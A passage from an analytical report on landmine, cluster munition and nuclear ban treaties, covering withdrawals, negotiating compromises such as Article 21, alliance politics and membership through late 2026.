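Norway's history as a founder probably matters more. It belonged to the core group and hosted the negotiations in Oslo, and one of the world's largest mine-clearance charities is Norwegian. In April 2025 its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, said he regretted Finland's decision to leave and argued that weakening the commitment would reduce the stigma on mines and make it easier for warring parties elsewhere to use them. Norway has since led a working group on a trust fund for the treaty, and in August 2026 it committed 580 million kroner to protecting civilians from mines and other explosives, according to the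 Counter-IED Report. By contrast, the five states that left all joined late, between 2003 and 2012. Finland rejected the ban in 1997 and joined fifteen years later.

No member of the core group has left, but this is limited evidence for the founder explanation because Norway is the only founder that borders Russia. The other founders have not faced the same choice. With a single case, nobody can say whether Norway would have stayed if it had Finland's border, or whether Finland would have stayed if it had hosted the Oslo conference.

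Party politics is the weakest of the four explanations. In the five parliaments, governing parties and most of their opponents voted to leave. Norway, which stayed, has a Labour government, but Lithuania's parliament voted 107 to 0 to leave under a coalition led by Social Democrats.

### How durable is the ban now?

The treaty has lost few members. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) counted 166 before the exits, including the Marshall Islands and Tonga, which joined in 2025 and were the first new members since 2017. Subtracting the five leavers and adding Lebanon, which joined in 2026, gives 162. So no state outside Russia's neighbourhood had followed the five by late November 2026. Greece and Turkey are still members. Belarus, a member of the CSTO, is also still bound by the ban, although Poland, Latvia and Lithuania may now lay mines along their borders with it.

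The losses look worse among the members with most reason to want landmines. Five of the six NATO members that border Russia have left. Most of the remaining 162 members face no comparable threat, so their staying is weaker evidence that the ban can last. Lebanon is an exception, and Norwegian People's Aid praised it in *Intersessional meetings of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) for joining amid a conflict on its own territory.

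Compliance has been less consistent than membership. Greece has still not finished destroying its stocks, years after its deadline, and neither has Ukraine. Mines have injured Thai soldiers near the border with Cambodia, another member, and the treaty's compliance committee has taken up the matter with both governments. But the original bargain of clearance in return for help still works for the mined countries. At the December 2025 meeting, twelve of them asked for more time, and Angola received an extension to the end of 2030. Croatia declared its clearance complete in March 2026. Funding is the bigger worry for this group. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) reports that donors are concentrating on a few countries at war, that other badly contaminated countries are getting much less, and that teams cleared less land in 2025 than the year before.

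The United States, the main security backer of the five states that left, set a bad example but did not push any of them to leave, as far as the public record shows. In December 2025 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to scrap the limits on American landmine use that the Biden administration had restored. The five states blamed Russia for their decision to leave.

Loyalty to allies made members defend the treaty more quietly. Campaigners at Humanity & Inclusion wrote in *No to the return of antipersonnel landmines* that the members "failed to defend the Treaty" when they met in June 2025. By December, 93 of them had backed statements against the exits, according to Donmez, and the final report noted the withdrawals "with regret" as a setback. Yet the report also described them as an exercise of national sovereignty, and Britain said only that it hoped they would be temporary.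 Eighteen states made a stronger joint statement, *Championing Humanitarian Disarmament and Mine Action*, as Champions of the Secretary-General's Campaign. Norway was the only NATO member among them. Belgium, Canada and the Netherlands, its NATO partners in the old core group, did not sign.

The decline is clearest in the ban's influence on states outside the treaty. In 2019 Jody Williams counted two such states that had recently used mines. The 2026 Landmine Monitor found new use by four: Russia, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran. It also found use by Ukraine and by armed groups in a dozen countries.

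Mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, a tenth more than in 2024 and the most since 2020. At least 1,955 of them died, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026). About 84 per cent were civilians. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) lists 1,891 casualties in Myanmar, the most of any country for the third year running, and 1,602 in Syria. Syria's total rose by more than half as people returned home after the fall of the Assad government. Neither country belongs to the treaty. The five exits cannot have caused the rise, since the first three took effect only four days before the end of 2025.

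The members were due to meet again in Geneva from 30 November to 4 December 2026, with Zambia as chair, and were expected to decide on the trust fund. In the ICRC's *Any use of anti-personnel mines, by anyone, anywhere and under any circumstances* (2026), the Red Cross vice-president called on the opening day for all such use to be condemned. The members had already condemned use "by any actor" in a December 2025 report that also recorded the departure of five of them.

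## What compromises held the cluster munition ban together?

Norway invited governments to Oslo in February 2007 to discuss a ban on cluster munitions. Many of the bomblets these weapons scatter fail to explode and lie in the ground like landmines. JURIST's *UK military to stop using 'dumb' cluster bombs* (2007) reports that 46 countries pledged at Oslo to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. The United States stayed away and rejected the call. The members of the CCW, the consensus forum that had disappointed supporters of a landmine ban, negotiated on cluster munitions for nearly seven weeks in 2008 without agreeing on a text.

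In the Oslo declaration, governments promised to ban cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". Both those that wanted to ban every type and those that thought their own types were acceptable could sign this, which postponed the argument between them for fifteen months.

A core group of Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway and Peru ran the process. Conferences in Lima, Vienna and Wellington led to the final negotiation in Dublin from 19 to 30 May 2008. As in the landmine talks, a state had to endorse the aim before it could vote. The Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Final Document* (2008) lists 107 participants and 20 observers, including Latvia, Poland, Romania, Turkey and Ukraine. If the participants could not reach general agreement, the rules called for a two-thirds vote, so 36 states could have blocked the text.

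The United States sent a delegation to the landmine talks but not to the Dublin conference. Many of its allies went to Dublin, and some of them owned large stocks of cluster munitions.

### Which weapons the treaty bans

On the first day, the British delegation sorted the others into three camps, according to the *Summary Record of First Session of the Committee of the Whole* (2008). One wanted to ban all conceivable cluster munitions, another wanted to exempt the types it used itself, and a third wanted criteria for deciding which cluster munitions were unacceptably harmful. Ten states had submitted a joint paper on such criteria: Australia, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands. All except Finland were treaty allies of the United States. Canada, which had led the landmine ban, argued that a sweeping definition would presume that no cluster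 munition could ever be accurate enough to be lawful.

Eight states formally proposed deleting the exemption: Argentina, Costa Rica, Ecuador, Guatemala, Lebanon, Mexico, Uruguay and Palau, a Pacific state that the United States is responsible for defending. Zambia, Nigeria and several other African states also opposed it. Laos, the country most contaminated by cluster munitions, rejected the idea that some of these weapons cause "acceptable" harm.

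The negotiators kept an exemption but made it very narrow. Under Article 2 of the Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008), a weapon that releases explosive submunitions escapes the ban only if it meets all five of these conditions:

- it contains fewer than ten submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
- each can detect and engage a single target;
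- each has an electronic mechanism that destroys it if it fails to go off;
- each has an electronic feature that deactivates it, for example when its battery runs down.

Norway proposed the weight limit, according to the *Summary Record of Eleventh Session of the Committee of the Whole* (2008). France backed it, and so did the ICRC, which thought it would stop manufacturers from making up for a limit on numbers in other ways. Finland objected that limits on number and weight would not keep up with technology, and Spain called the number arbitrary and complained that the draft favoured one way of delivering the weapon over others.

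Spain had a point, because the exemption let Germany, France and Sweden keep modern anti-tank weapons that their own industries made. The German SMArt 155 and the French-Swedish BONUS, artillery shells that each release two heavy submunitions designed to find and hit a vehicle, satisfy its conditions. But the conference president, the Irish ambassador Dáithí O'Ceallaigh, said that the text banned every cluster munition ever used in war. The Cluster Munition Coalition, the campaigners' network, accepted the exemption because it covered weapons that do not affect a wide area or leave large numbers of duds.

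Several states that owned cluster munitions also wanted a transition period in which they could keep using them after joining. Germany consulted the other delegations and found that the disagreement was mainly between states that had the weapon and states that did not. It suggested a limited "phasing out", perhaps only for territorial defence. O'Ceallaigh left this out. Instead, the owners got eight years to destroy their stocks, with possible four-year extensions. The draft had allowed six years, and Britain had asked for ten.

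### Britain gives up its last two types

Campaigners saw Britain as a leader of the states trying to weaken the treaty. It had retired its "dumb" cluster munitions in March 2007 but kept those it considered smart. The Irish Times' *UK may scrap cluster bomb arsenal* reports that it still had two types by the time of the Dublin conference: the M85, an Israeli-designed artillery weapon used in Iraq in 2003 and in Lebanon in 2006, and the M73, fired from Apache helicopters. openDemocracy's *Stop using cluster bombs say top brass* reports that the defence ministry had reclassified the Apache weapon to keep it out of the 2007 ban. Officials put the failure rate of the smart types at 2.3 per cent, but outside experts' estimates ran as high as 10 per cent. Several retired commanders, including General Sir Michael Rose, urged the government to give up the weapons.

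On 21 May, two days into the conference, the prime minister, Gordon Brown, told the defence ministry to reassess the remaining weapons. On 28 May he announced that Britain would scrap them all. *UK to scrap cluster bombs as call for world ban renewed* (Colin Brown, 2008) reports that the prime minister overruled his defence chiefs and said he hoped to "break the log jam" in Dublin.

The delegations accepted the text that evening. The conference records suggest that the British move played a smaller role than newspapers reported. O'Ceallaigh's mediators had already circulated compromise texts on the definition and on joint operations on 27 May, and he distributed his complete draft on the morning of the 28th. France had moved first among the countries with large stockpiles, announcing by 26 May that it was withdrawing its M26 rockets, more than 80 per cent of its stock. So Britain probably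 did not change the text much. But it was the government best placed to organise resistance to a strict definition, and once it had given up the M85, nobody else had much reason to fight for similar weapons. The *Summary Record of Sixteenth Session of the Committee of the Whole* (2008) shows that delegations accepted the package one after another in under three and a half hours, without a vote. Germany's ministries announced the next day that it would renounce all its cluster munitions too.

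It must have helped that the same draft gave Britain what it wanted on its alliance with the United States.

### Article 21

The treaty forbids members to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what it prohibits. The United States intended to keep its cluster munitions, so allied governments worried that their own soldiers might count as assisting, for example if a British officer helped to plan an operation in which American aircraft dropped cluster bombs. The British delegation pointed out that its criminal law punishes anyone who aids or procures an offence. Japan said that the success of the conference depended on solving this problem. Australia, Canada, Denmark, Germany, Italy, Lithuania and the Netherlands also pressed for a clause to address it.

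Most of the resistance to the interoperability provision came from Latin America. According to the *Summary Record of Tenth Session of the Committee of the Whole* (2008), Mexico said interoperability had no place in the treaty. Venezuela feared that it would create two classes of member, one of which could still benefit from the weapon. Argentina objected that the allies had first asked for protection from the ban on assistance, but the draft now made an exception to the whole of Article 1, which contains all the basic prohibitions. Zambia, speaking for the African group, disliked the idea but treated it as part of a compromise. Campaigners complained that governments were negotiating on behalf of the United States, which did not attend.

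Christine Schraner, a Swiss ambassador, drafted the compromise in Article 21. It requires members to encourage other states to join, tell them about the members' obligations, and make their "best efforts" to discourage them from using cluster munitions. Paragraph 3 then allows members and their soldiers, despite the prohibitions in Article 1, to "engage in military cooperation and operations" with non-members that might use the weapon. Under paragraph 4, a member still may not develop, produce or acquire cluster munitions, itself stockpile, transfer or use them, or expressly request their use where the choice of munitions is "within its exclusive control".

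The last words mean that a Canadian unit under fire can ask for American air support without breaking the treaty, even if an American commander chooses cluster bombs. Whether the Canadians could ask for cluster bombs by name, knowing that an American would decide, depends on how strictly one reads "exclusive".

About twenty delegations spoke in favour of a clause of this kind, well short of the 36 needed to block the text. The opponents could perhaps have outvoted them, but they gave way because a ban without the countries that owned the stockpiles would have destroyed very few weapons.

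### How members read the clause

States recorded their disagreement over the clause on joint operations as soon as the conference adopted the text. In the *Summary Record of Fourth Session of the Plenary and Closing Ceremony* (2008), Norway said the clause left no loopholes, and Canada said it strengthened the treaty by protecting joint operations. Iceland understood it as addressing joint operations without allowing members to depart from their specific obligations. Argentina thought it should not be in the treaty. The Cluster Munition Coalition had already called it the "only stain" on the treaty.

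The convention left open whether a member may host an ally's stockpile or let an ally move cluster munitions across its territory. An earlier draft mentioned hosting foreign forces, but the final text does not. Zambia declared its understanding that Article 21 would not allow indefinite stockpiling or transit. Britain seems to have agreed about stockpiles, since the Guardian's *US cluster bombs to be banned from UK* (2008) reported that American forces would no longer be able to keep cluster bombs at their British bases.

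Transit is harder to settle because, under the treaty, a transfer "involves, in addition to the physical movement" of the weapons into or out of a country, the transfer of title and control. Under a literal reading, an American shell that crosses a member's territory while remaining under American ownership and control has not been transferred. Campaigners said in Dublin that every state understood the ban to cover transit, and the record of that session shows nobody contradicting them, but the wording supports the opposite reading. Their better argument is that allowing transit is a form of banned assistance. Human Rights Watch argued in a statement carried by Common Dreams (2009) that the ban on assistance is broad, and that Article 21 lets members take part in joint operations but not help an ally use the weapon.

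Canada took the permissive side. Its implementing law protects Canadian soldiers who, in combined operations, direct or authorise activities that may involve an ally's use of cluster munitions.

### American cluster munitions for Ukraine

In July 2023 the United States announced that it would send Ukraine cluster munitions, mainly because ordinary artillery shells were running short. Neither country has joined the ban, nor has Russia, which had used the weapon in Ukraine since 2022. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions states should uphold ban treaty* (2025) counts at least seven American transfers between July 2023 and October 2024.

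America's allies objected only mildly to its decision to send cluster munitions to Ukraine. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, noted that Britain belonged to a treaty that discouraged their use. Spain and Canada also distanced themselves from the decision. Germany's president, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, who had signed the treaty as foreign minister in 2008, said that Germany was still right to oppose the weapon but should not obstruct America.

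Some of the shipments apparently crossed Germany, according to Particle News' *New Monitor report finds over 1200 civilian casualties from cluster munitions*, a summary of the campaigners' annual report. If so, this is the situation Zambia worried about in Dublin. Article 21 is a weak defence, because carrying weapons to Ukraine is not obviously a joint operation between Germany and the United States. Germany could rely instead on the definition of a transfer, but it would still have to explain why knowingly letting the weapons through was not assistance. It would be a stretch to call allowing the transit either a clear breach or "best efforts" to discourage use.

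Supplies to Ukraine may soon resume. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026) says the United States and Turkey have disclosed plans to send more cluster munitions there. Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026* (2026) says the State Department told Congress in August 2026 of a planned delivery of nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions. Israel has also restarted production to fulfil a three-year contract with the United States.

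### Lithuania leaves

Lithuania gave notice in September 2024 that it would leave the cluster munition ban, and its withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. It was the first state to leave a humanitarian arms control treaty, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. The ban's members urged it to reconsider at their September 2024 meeting, as the ICRC notes, and at least 47 countries condemned its exit.

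In Dublin, Lithuania asked for an interoperability clause and got one, though it also said it would have liked a stronger treaty. The clause solved the problem of fighting beside Americans abroad, but it didn't help a government that expected to fight on its own territory and wanted no limits on the weapons it could use there.

Campaigners warned of a "domino effect" from Lithuania's withdrawal. The landmine treaty withdrawals that followed suggest they were right about humanitarian treaties in general, but no other state had followed Lithuania out of the cluster munition ban by September 2026. Mines Action Canada (2026) counts 112 members, the same number as before Lithuania left, because Vanuatu joined in September 2025.

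This stability is less impressive than it looks, because most of the states that might have followed Lithuania out had never joined. Estonia and Finland took part in the Dublin negotiations and said they would study the text, but did not join. Latvia and Poland were only observers. Norway is now the only member that borders Russia by land. Poland and Romania, but not Lithuania, are among the nine countries where researchers found new production of cluster munitions in the latest reporting period.

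The members met in Vientiane, Laos, from 14 to 18 September 2026 for their third review conference. A working paper of the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) called for "a proactive and principled response" to Lithuania's withdrawal and to new transfers and use. Another described the withdrawal as an exercise of national sovereignty. The treaty has a new five-year action plan, according to CEOBS's *New cluster munition action plan shows continuing momentum on climate and environment* (2026).

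### Did Article 21 save the ban or hollow it out?

The destruction of stockpiles supports the view that the clause saved the ban. Mines Action Canada reports that 42 members have destroyed 1.49 million cluster munitions containing 179 million submunitions. Most of these belonged to European members of NATO, which had insisted on the clause. Researchers have not confirmed any use, production or transfer by a member since it joined. If members had treated the clause as a licence to break the ban, one would expect at least a few cases after more than fifteen years.

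The argument that the clause hollowed out the ban starts with the landmine treaty. Most of NATO joined that treaty without such a clause, so the allies might well have done the same with cluster munitions. The clause gave members a general permission to cooperate with users of the weapon, and when the United States began supplying it to Ukraine, they had a legal reason to say little. The ban certainly has little influence on outsiders. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine used cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026, although Thailand had welcomed the treaty as an observer in Dublin. According to MAG, casualties rose by almost 240 per cent in 2025, to at least 1,063, of whom 927 were in Ukraine.

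The first case seems stronger, to the extent that the two can be compared. The landmine precedent shows that some allies would have joined without a clause. But mines mostly stay where an army puts them, while American aircraft and artillery might fire cluster munitions in support of any allied unit, so Britain and Japan had more reason to worry this time. A stricter treaty also seems unlikely to have stopped the American shipments to Ukraine, since members' governments wanted Ukraine to have more ammunition. The clause probably did make their objections quieter, and it was broader than it needed to be. An exception only to the ban on assistance, which Argentina thought was what the allies had originally asked for, would have protected the soldiers.

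## Why did the nuclear ban divide the states that had banned landmines together?

Article 21 let Britain, Canada and Germany join the cluster munition ban, because their soldiers could still fight beside Americans who used the weapon. A similar clause could not have solved their problem with the nuclear ban, because allies rely on the American threat to use nuclear weapons, which they hope will deter an attack. The nuclear ban treaty prohibits the threat as well as the use, and it forbids members to assist or encourage either, so an ally that joined would have to give up American nuclear protection. It also forbids hosting another state's nuclear weapons, which several NATO members do.

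### From the humanitarian conferences to the vote

Some of these allies nevertheless helped start the process. NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* traces the ban to the Humanitarian Initiative, a group of states without nuclear weapons that wanted disarmament diplomacy to address the weapons' effects on people. The main forum for that diplomacy was the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which recognises five nuclear-weapon states, obliges them to negotiate disarmament in good faith, and bars every other member from acquiring the weapons. In May 2012 Switzerland read a statement on the humanitarian question to the NPT's members on behalf of sixteen states, including two NATO members, Norway and Denmark.

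Norway hosted the first conference on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons in Oslo in March 2013, and 127 states attended. Mexico hosted the second in Nayarit in February 2014, with 146 states, and Austria the third in Vienna that December, with 158. Doctors, scientists and aid agencies described what a nuclear explosion would do to a city, and the Red Cross warned that nobody could organise adequate relief afterwards. The five recognised nuclear powers boycotted Oslo and Nayarit, but the United States and Britain attended Vienna.

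The allies became uneasy once discussion moved from the consequences of nuclear weapons to a ban. In October 2013 Australia organised a rival statement that banning the weapons would not eliminate them unless the states that owned them took part. Austria issued a pledge in Vienna to "fill the legal gap" for prohibiting and eliminating nuclear weapons. It became known as the Humanitarian Pledge, and 127 states eventually endorsed it, none of them NATO members.

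The NPT's 2015 review conference then ended without agreement, which weakened the argument for leaving the matter to the NPT. A UN working group in Geneva recommended in August 2016, by 68 votes to 22, that negotiations on a ban begin the next year. The core group of Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa took the proposal to the General Assembly. Its disarmament committee approved it on 27 October by 123 votes to 38, with 16 abstentions, and the full Assembly confirmed the decision in December.

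Elayne Whyte Gómez of Costa Rica chaired the negotiations, which took place in New York in March, June and July 2017. As in Oslo and Dublin, no single state could block the text. On 7 July, 122 states voted for it, the Netherlands voted against and Singapore abstained. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part, and its government did so only because parliament insisted.

### Who stayed away

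Fourteen governments made up the core groups of the landmine and cluster munition bans. Eight of them now belong to the nuclear ban: Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Peru, the Philippines and South Africa. Colombia has signed but not ratified. The five that stayed out are Switzerland and all four NATO members of the core groups, Belgium, Canada, the Netherlands and Norway.

Norway reversed its position most sharply. Espen Barth Eide, the foreign minister who hosted the Oslo conference in 2013, holds the same post today and keeps his country out of the treaty. A Conservative-led government took office later in 2013 and voted against negotiations in 2016, but Labour has not joined the treaty either since returning to power in 2021.

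Canada launched the landmine treaty without waiting for the countries that owned the most mines. But in June 2017 its prime minister, Justin Trudeau, told parliament that it was "sort of useless" for countries without nuclear arms to hold disarmament talks. Canada treated the two weapons differently because its defence depends on American nuclear weapons, as it never did on American landmines.

NATO also behaved differently. It had taken no common position on landmines in 1997. On 17 October 2016, ten days before the UN committee voted on the resolution for a nuclear ban, the United States sent its allies a paper urging them to vote against it rather than abstain, and to stay out of any negotiations that followed. All of them voted against except the Netherlands, which abstained. On the day the treaty opened for signature in September 2017, NATO's governing council issued a joint statement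 rejecting it.

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a network of campaign groups that borrowed much of its method from the landmine campaign, says NATO membership does not rule out joining the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW). NATO's founding treaty never mentions nuclear weapons, and ICAN's *Will Spain vote to join the TPNW* calls the supposed obstacle a political choice. NATO governments point to their agreed strategy, which describes NATO as a nuclear alliance for as long as such weapons exist.

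ICAN is probably right that a member could legally renounce nuclear protection and keep the rest of the alliance, much as France belongs to NATO but not to its nuclear planning group. But that member would have to stop endorsing joint statements that praise deterrence, since these arguably encourage the threat of nuclear use, which the treaty prohibits. It would also be the first ally to say publicly that it did not want the guarantee, at a time when Russia is threatening NATO members that support Ukraine with nuclear weapons. These are large demands on a government, and the treaty would not remove any Russian warheads in return.

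### Members with nuclear-armed allies

Some countries with nuclear-armed allies did join the ban. The British campaign group CND's *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons signature and ratification updates* (2019) lists Thailand, New Zealand and Palau among the first 24 members. The Philippines ratified in 2021. The United States has defence commitments to all four, although it suspended its obligations to New Zealand in 1986 after that country turned away nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships.

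None of these states hosts American nuclear weapons or includes them in its own defence plans. Thailand and the Philippines had already joined a treaty keeping South-East Asia free of nuclear weapons, New Zealand belonged to a similar one for the South Pacific, and Palau's first constitution restricted them. Joining the ban therefore did little harm to their relations with Washington. The same is true of most members from Latin America and Africa, which have their own regional treaties.

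Kazakhstan is a stranger case, since its ally is Russia. The Soviet Union carried out more than 450 nuclear tests at Semipalatinsk in the Kazakh steppe, and Kazakhstan gave up the warheads it inherited in 1991. It has built a diplomatic identity on this record. ICAN's *At the UN* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan argued for disarmament at the General Assembly in September 2026 alongside South Africa, which built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. The Astana Times' *UN Nuclear Ban Treaty Gets Majority of States on Board* reports that Kyrgyzstan, another CSTO member, signed the ban in September 2025. Kyrgyzstan had abstained on the 2016 resolution.

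Two of Russia's treaty allies have signed or joined the ban, while none of America's NATO allies has. Both of Russia's allies already belonged to a Central Asian nuclear-weapon-free zone, and Russia does not organise its alliance around shared nuclear planning as NATO does, so the difference does not show that Russia is more tolerant of its allies' choices than the United States is. Belarus, which now hosts Russian nuclear weapons, has not joined.

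### Two near-joiners

Sweden and Switzerland voted for the text of the nuclear ban treaty in 2017 but then declined to sign it. Neither was under a nuclear umbrella at the time, so their decisions suggest that alliance politics can influence states outside the alliances.

Swedish newspapers reported in 2017 that the American defence secretary, Jim Mattis, had warned his Swedish counterpart by letter that signing the nuclear ban treaty would harm military cooperation. A government inquiry advised against joining in January 2019, and that July the foreign minister, Margot Wallström, who had championed the treaty, announced that Sweden would not sign for now. Sweden joined NATO in 2024, which makes it very unlikely to sign.

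The Swiss government gave a more candid reason in 2018, saying that if Switzerland were attacked, it might want to defend itself together with nuclear-armed states and did not want to rule out their protection in advance. Parliament asked the government to sign the treaty anyway, but in March 2024 the government again decided not to.

### What American pressure achieved

In October 2020, days before the treaty's fiftieth ratification, the United States also told states that had ratified it that they had made "a strategic error" and should withdraw, according to a letter that the Associated Press obtained. No member has withdrawn.

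The treaty's members withstood American pressure very well, but most had no American security guarantee to lose, so they had less at stake than a NATO member would have. The pressure worked on governments that depended on the United States and had not yet committed themselves. It is harder to show that it kept any particular government out, since most states under the American nuclear umbrella would have opposed the treaty without a letter telling them to.

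### The observers, 2022 to 2026

Whether US allies attend the treaty's meetings as observers gives a finer measure of how far they will risk displeasing the United States. The treaty invites non-members to these meetings, where they can speak and submit papers but not vote. Observing places no obligation on an ally, but it shows that the ally takes the ban seriously, which the United States would rather it did not do.

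The nuclear ban treaty's members first met in Vienna in June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Australia came as observers. Belgium, Germany and Norway came again in 2023, but the Netherlands did not. Those three did not attend the third meeting, in March 2025.

*Norway Skips UN Nuclear Ban Talks* (Teige, 2026) follows the Norwegian case from 2023 to 2026. In 2023 Norway told the meeting that attending was not a step towards joining and that it fully supported NATO's deterrent. Eide told parliament that he sent no observers in 2025 because the threat had grown and NATO needed unity. In October 2026 he still defended the value of being present where people discuss disarmament. Five days before the Review Conference opened, he said the government had not decided whether to attend, and on the opening morning campaigners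 found no Norwegian delegation there.

Japan has never attended the ban treaty's meetings as an observer. Its foreign minister, Toshimitsu Motegi, announced in November 2026 that it would still not do so. According to News On Japan's *Japan Declines to Attend Nuclear Disarmament Conference as Observer*, he argued that disarmament cannot progress without the nuclear-armed countries. Survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki have for years pressed the government to attend.

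Australia, by contrast, has observed every meeting, and in 2026 it sent the deputy speaker of its lower house, Sharon Claydon. The Japanese campaigner Kawasaki (2026), in *オーストラリアは下院副議長がオブザーバー参加*, calls this the country's most senior representation so far. Since Labor took office in 2022, Australia has also abstained on the yearly UN resolution supporting the treaty, which it used to vote against. When it first abstained, the American embassy in Canberra publicly warned that the ban would not allow the United States to keep protecting its allies with nuclear weapons.

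The governing Labor Party has promised more than this. In 2018 Anthony Albanese, now prime minister, got the party to commit to signing and ratifying the treaty. Evans (2026) notes in the campaign release *Deputy Speaker must take Australia to nuclear weapon ban treaty review* that the party reaffirmed the commitment in July 2026, and that Claydon's constituency, Newcastle, is a possible future base for nuclear-capable American submarines. The government has been in office for more than four years and has not set a date for signing or ratifying.

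The United States has kept every umbrella state from signing the ban, but it has not kept all of them away from the treaty's meetings. Russia seems to have done more than Washington to make the European observers stop attending. They had attended while the war in Ukraine was already under way, so the invasion alone does not explain why they left, but Eide's reasons were all about Russia and allied unity. Australia, which still attends, is also under US protection but has no neighbour like Russia.

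### Counting the members

Press reports give different totals depending on whether they include states that have only signed. The Arms Control Association's figures for September 2025 can also mislead, because the 74 ratifications already included the 4 accessions. The treaty then had 74 members, not 78, and 25 states had signed without ratifying, not 21. Kawasaki (2026), in *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます*, counts accessions separately, giving 95 signatures, 70 of them followed by ratification, and 5 accessions as of 6 September 2026.

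| Date | Members | Signed only | Total | Latest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2025 | 74 | 25 | 99 | Ghana ratified, Kyrgyzstan signed |
| 6 September 2026 | 75 | 25 | 100 | Tonga acceded |
| 30 November 2026 | 75 | 26 | 101 | Gabon signed |

*One Year In* (Sanders-Zakre and Shelden, 2026), by two ICAN staff members, calculates that 99 states were 50.3 per cent of those eligible to join the nuclear ban treaty. That implies 197 eligible states, including a few that are not UN members. The share is now just over 51 per cent.

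### The first Review Conference

The South African ambassador Xolisa Mabhongo presided over the five-day conference, which ended on 4 December 2026. WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report, counts 75 members, 26 signatories and 46 observers, almost 150 states in all, but does not name the observers. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) describes Australia, Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries as absent too. None of them has joined the treaty, but Australia did attend the conference.

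It was a bad time for disarmament. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, had expired in February with nothing to replace it. The NPT's latest review conference was the third in a row to end without agreement, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). But according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026), the ban's members adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus. Consensus is much easier among these states because none of them has nuclear weapons.

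The declaration attacks what it calls "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and says it is imperative to end reliance on nuclear weapons in military doctrines. It also warns that AI in nuclear command, control, communication and early warning systems could raise the risks, and calls on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports that experts had raised the same worry at a forum before the conference. Austria and Mexico held an event on the issue with ICAN during the week of the conference. The demand for human control is modest compared with the rest of the text, because a state can meet it and keep its whole arsenal, but no nuclear-armed state was there to respond.

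Help for victims of nuclear testing was the most practical item on the agenda. A report written for the conference had recommended a UN trust fund with voluntary contributions and a committee to negotiate its rules. The ban's members postponed the fund but pledged to work towards it, and meanwhile agreed on a UN-run programme to match affected communities with offers of help from governments and charities. The landmine treaty's members, which included Canada, Japan and most of Western Europe, paid for clearance on a large scale. The nuclear ban has few rich members, and none of the states that carried out the tests has joined.

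### Does a ban without nuclear states change anything?

Critics say, correctly, that the treaty has not removed a single warhead. More than 12,000 remain, and the president of the General Assembly told the conference that he expected the number to grow. The treaty also has no working system for verifying disarmament. The Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance* explains that the treaty leaves the choice of a verifying authority for later. Defenders answer that the landmine ban also began without the main owners of landmines and still made the weapon less acceptable. They add that stigma first affects the states, companies and voters around the owners.

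The ban's effects should show up early in finance. The Dutch pension fund ABP cited the new treaty when it announced in January 2018 that it would sell its investments in nuclear weapons producers. Campaigners' surveys found 338 financial institutions with substantial investments in such companies in 2021 and 260 in the one published in early 2025. But the value of the shares and bonds they held rose between the last two surveys, and several European investors have loosened their rules on arms companies since 2022. The treaty's text does not mention financing. The ban seems to have given some cautious funds a reason to sell without making it harder for the manufacturers to raise money.

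The evidence from domestic politics is also mixed. Melissa Parke, who heads ICAN, credited the conference with two moves by nuclear powers: Britain opened an inquiry into the treatment of its nuclear test veterans the week before, and France widened its compensation law for test victims during the conference week. The timing is consistent with her claim, but British veterans and French Polynesians had been campaigning on these issues for decades. In June 2026, Finland's parliament backed lifting the country's total ban on nuclear weapons (Euronews, *Finland's parliament passes bill in support of lifting total ban*, 2026), and Japanese politicians are debating whether to let American nuclear weapons into the country.

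The nuclear ban treaty's growth has slowed. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* compares it with the other main treaties on weapons of mass destruction and finds that it fell behind them around early 2021, about three and a half years after it opened for signature. The treaty took three years to reach 50 members and five more to reach 74, and only Tonga joined in the next fourteen months. At least 21 of the states that voted for the text in 2017 have not signed it.

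More ratifications from states without nuclear allies would not add much to the treaty's influence, but it would gain more if a state that relies on an ally's nuclear weapons joined. Spain has come closest to doing so in Europe. The left-wing party Sumar, a junior partner in the government, put a motion to parliament's foreign affairs committee calling for Spain to advance its accession, with a vote due on 22 September 2026. ICAN's own poll found 80 per cent of Spaniards in favour of joining. ICAN also says that the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, committed in 2018 to signing, though The Diplomat in Spain's *Sumar calls for Spain to join the Treaty* (2025) records that Spain rejected the treaty that year. In February 2026 Sánchez called nuclear deterrence "a roulette". Spain had not signed when the Review Conference opened.

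## Why do alignments on internet governance keep changing?

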